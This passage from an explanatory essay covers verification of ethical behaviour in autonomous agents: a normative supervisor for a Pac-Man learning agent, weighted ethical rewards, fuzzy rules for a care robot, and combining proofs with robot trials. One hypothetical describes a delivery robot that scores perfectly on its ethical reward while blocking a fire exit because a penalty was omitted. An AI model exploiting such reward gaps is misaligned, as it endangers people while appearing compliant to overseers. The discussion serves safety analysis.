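4. The agent picks the remaining move with the highest estimated reward.

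Because Pac-Man cannot predict where a ghost will go, the norms forbid any move that could reasonably lead to eating a scared ghost, including moving to a square next to one.

Neufeld and colleagues claim that step 3 produces either an empty set or a set of moves that all comply with the norms, and they sketch a proof. If the norms require and forbid the same move, the prover returns no usable answer and the set is empty. Otherwise, the supervisor considers only possible moves and discards any that conflict with a prohibition or an obligation. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learned or on the layout of the maze, but it assumes that the prover works correctly, that the positions are right and that the logical norms express what their writers meant.

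The claim does not guarantee that Pac-Man never eats a ghost. If two scared ghosts approach from opposite ends of a corridor, every move may be forbidden, including standing still. The supervisor then chooses a "lesser evil" by scoring each move as the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picking the highest. This score weighs trivial and serious norms equally, which may be acceptable in a game but would not be in a hospital.

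Only runs of the game can show how often such traps arise. The game is a fair test because the norm conflicts with what the agent learned. The maximum score is 2,170 points, but only 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts, so an unsupervised agent could score higher by eating them. Pac-Man still broke the norms in some games. Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's log of the violations to write additional norms, and then achieved full compliance in a "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost.

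*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with a different reasoning program and tests it in 1,000 games. One norm forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run into it, but Pac-Man can still end up eating a ghost. All the games began in the same state, so even if none had contained a violation, they would have provided little evidence about games that start in other states.

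Another limit is that the supervisor evaluates one move at a time, so a move can comply with every norm and still take Pac-Man into a corridor where a violation is unavoidable. Dennis and colleagues noted the same limit in their consequence engine.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) compares the supervisor with shielding, which calculates in advance which actions would take a learning agent into unsafe states and blocks them. The supervisor does its reasoning during play, so its users can change the norms without retraining the agent. Its logic can also express duties that arise only after a violation, such as a driver's duty to stop and help after hitting someone. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the temporal logic used for shielding cannot properly express such duties.

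The supervisor can also help to train the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tests this in a smaller maze with one ghost. Experimenters have to switch the supervisor off to test what such an agent has learned. With it on, an agent that has learned nothing about the norms could still behave well, because the supervisor removes the forbidden moves. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) writes that existing ways of teaching norms to such agents, including those used with the supervisor, can handle only some sets of norms, and proposes improvements.

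Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, verify the learned strategy itself. One of their algorithms model-checks whether an agent has the right obligations, and another changes the agent's strategy until it meets them. They demonstrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of decision-making neural networks. A result about a simplified model applies to the original network only if the two make the same choices. A natural way to test this is to compare their choices in a sample of situations.

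### Rewards that make ethical behaviour the best strategy

Designers can also change what the agent learns by adding ethical rewards to its task rewards. Neufeld and colleagues object that this often offers only limited guarantees. Research on "ethical environments" provides a stronger guarantee. In that research, an ethical policy is one that puts the ethical objective before the agent's own. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a weight *w* and adds it to the task reward. With a suitable weight, the policy with the highest total reward is provably ethical in this sense.

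The calculation below uses invented rewards to show why the weight matters. In it, a delivery robot passes someone who has fallen, and it can ignore them, help after finishing its delivery, or help at once.

| Policy | Task reward | Ethical reward | Total, *w* = 0.5 | Total, *w* = 1.5 | Total, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Help later | 8 | 3 | 9.5 | **12.5** | 17 |
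| Help at once | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | **19** |

Helping at once gives a higher total than helping later if 4 + 5*w* > 8 + 3*w*, or *w* > 2, and a higher total than ignoring the person if 4 + 5*w* > 10, or *w* > 1.2. Any weight above 2 therefore makes helping at once the best policy. In an environment with a finite number of policies, the designer can always find a large enough weight, because the most ethical policy has a higher ethical reward than the less ethical ones.

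The proof concerns the best policy, but a real agent may stop learning before it finds that policy. With *w* = 2.1, helping at once earns 14.5 and helping later earns 14.3, so a small error in the agent's estimates could make it help later, even though the theorem holds. With *w* = 3, the difference is 2 points, so the agent can make larger errors and still choose correctly. Training the agent in simulation shows whether it reaches the ethical policy in a reasonable time and with a reasonable margin.

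Neither the theorem nor a simulation that uses the same rewards can show that the ethical rewards are right. If the designer gave 5 points for helping and forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, the robot might learn to park in front of the exit while it helps. The training record would show a perfect ethical score, so someone would have to watch the robot, or think of fire exits independently, to notice the omission.

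### Rules that pass a structural check but lack a factor

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) first check a set of rules for structural faults and then compare the rules with experts' opinions. In their case study, a care robot's patient refuses to take medicine. The rules estimate the risk of harm from the patient's mental state and the severity of their condition.

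| Severity | Good mental state | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Dyoub and Lisi translated these rules into a Petri net and found no missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning or redundancy.

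They then compared the rules with a reference model developed with experts, which included a third factor, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Under the original rules, the robot accepts the refusal of a patient in a good mental state whose condition is of medium severity. Under the reference model, it tries again later if the long-term consequences are medium or high. The structural check could not have found this omission, because nothing in the original rules referred to long-term consequences.

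Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and rule, then worked through two test cases. They calculate how strongly a rule supports its conclusion by multiplying the rule's certainty, a value between 0 and 1, by the lowest degree of truth among its conditions. One case passed. In the other, the reference model required support above 0.7 for trying again later, but the rules gave only 0.64, so Dyoub and Lisi concluded that their model still contained errors.

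The conclusion is correct, but the printed calculation leaves out a step. Two rules apply in turn, each with a certainty of 0.8. The first gives 0.64 for low risk. Multiplying by the second rule's certainty gives 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 for trying again later. Even if every condition were completely true, this route could give at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no patient could pass the test this way.

The reference model gives the two rules the same certainty values, so it fails its own test. Either the certainty values or the threshold of 0.7 must be wrong. Comparing the robot's rules with the reference would not show which is wrong, because both contain the same values. A developer who trusted the reference completely could spend a long time looking for the fault in the wrong place.

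Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that estimates risk, and were still working on the rest of the system. Their tests were calculations on paper, with no robot or patient, so the study supports combining a structural check with expert opinion but provides little evidence of how the robot would perform on a ward.

### How well the reasons for combining hold up

These cases are strong evidence that different parts of a machine need different checks. BERT 2 was supposed to start each handover at restricted speed. The PRISM model did not include speeds, so it could not be used to check this requirement. The robot broke the requirement in 20 of the 98 trials with a result and in 63 of 500 simulations.

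A trial may reveal little about the reasons for an action. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a car may speed because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A verifier with access to the car's beliefs could tell the two apart.

Experiments are also a good way to test the assumptions behind a proof, as the slipping table leg and the trapped Pac-Man show. But they test only assumptions that the experimenters allow to fail, so a hundred trials with cooperative volunteers could not test the assumption that people are always ready.

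A proof covers rare cases only if its model includes them. According to the first PRISM model, a handover fails about five times in a million. Supporting such a low rate by trials alone would take around 580,000 runs without a failure, by the 3/*n* calculation. The real robot failed 12 times in 100. PRISM's calculation was exact, but the model omitted the common causes of failure. A proof is therefore most useful for something like the supervisor's filter, where the argument is the same for every position in the maze.

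There is less evidence that counterexamples from a model checker lead to useful experiments. The nearest example is in the BERT 2 study, where Webster and colleagues used a second model checker, UPPAAL, to find sequences of human actions that would take the robot through a complete handover. They then filled in details, such as how hard the person pulled, and ran the sequences in the simulator. These sequences were examples of what they wanted to test, not counterexamples to a failed proof. In most of the cases described here, failures in simulations or trials instead led researchers to correct a model or add a norm. When AJPF found a counterexample in their decision rules, Bremner and colleagues added an assumption rather than running a new trial.

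The final reason for combining methods is that they test different criteria. A structural check can show that a set of rules has no contradictions, but experts have to judge whether the rules cover the right factors. Neither check can replace the other or confirm its result. Two techniques corroborate each other only if they measure the same thing, as the three estimates of the handover rate did.

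### The cost of a second check, and mistakes that both share

Webster and colleagues describe the extra modelling effort as an evident limitation of their approach. They had to write the PRISM model, extend the simulator, translate the requirements for each, build a test rig, obtain approval from an ethics committee and recruit volunteers. Computing was a small part of the work. At 69 seconds each, the 500 simulations took less than ten hours, and PRISM took no more than about two minutes to build the final model and check any one property. A more detailed model might have covered speed and distance as well, but state explosion could have made it impossible to check.

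They reply that cheap techniques can save money on expensive ones. For example, the simulator's grip failures led them to test the robot's grip before they involved volunteers. This argument is convincing if the cheap model already exists or will be useful again. If the only question had been whether the robot met the 95% requirement, the formal model would have been unnecessary.

The more serious objection is that two checks can share a mistake and give false confidence. Two checks that each independently miss 10% of a robot's faults would together miss only 1%. But if 20% of the faults are mistakes in the specification that both checks use, neither will find those, and the combination will miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. A third check based on the same specification would reduce this only to about 20.1%.

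It is hard to avoid using the same specification for proofs and experiments. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. Somebody has to interpret the standard, and the same interpretation may then determine both the formula to be proved and what counts as success in a trial. Webster and colleagues warn against model checking and testing the same formal model, because errors in it could affect both. They cite earlier robot navigation work by Kirwan and colleagues, who built their simulator and formal model separately for this reason.

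Interpreting the requirements separately for each method can help in the same way. BERT 2 was required to hand over the leg if the person was ready. The simulator's checking program counted a person as ready if the robot's sensors reported it, and the robot passed in all 446 cases. In the trials, the experimenters judged readiness by watching the volunteers, and the robot passed in only 88 of 98. The difference led Webster and colleagues to notice that the simulator's version of the requirement ignored sensor errors. If the experimenters had also relied on the sensors, they would have left out the ten failures and recorded a perfect result.
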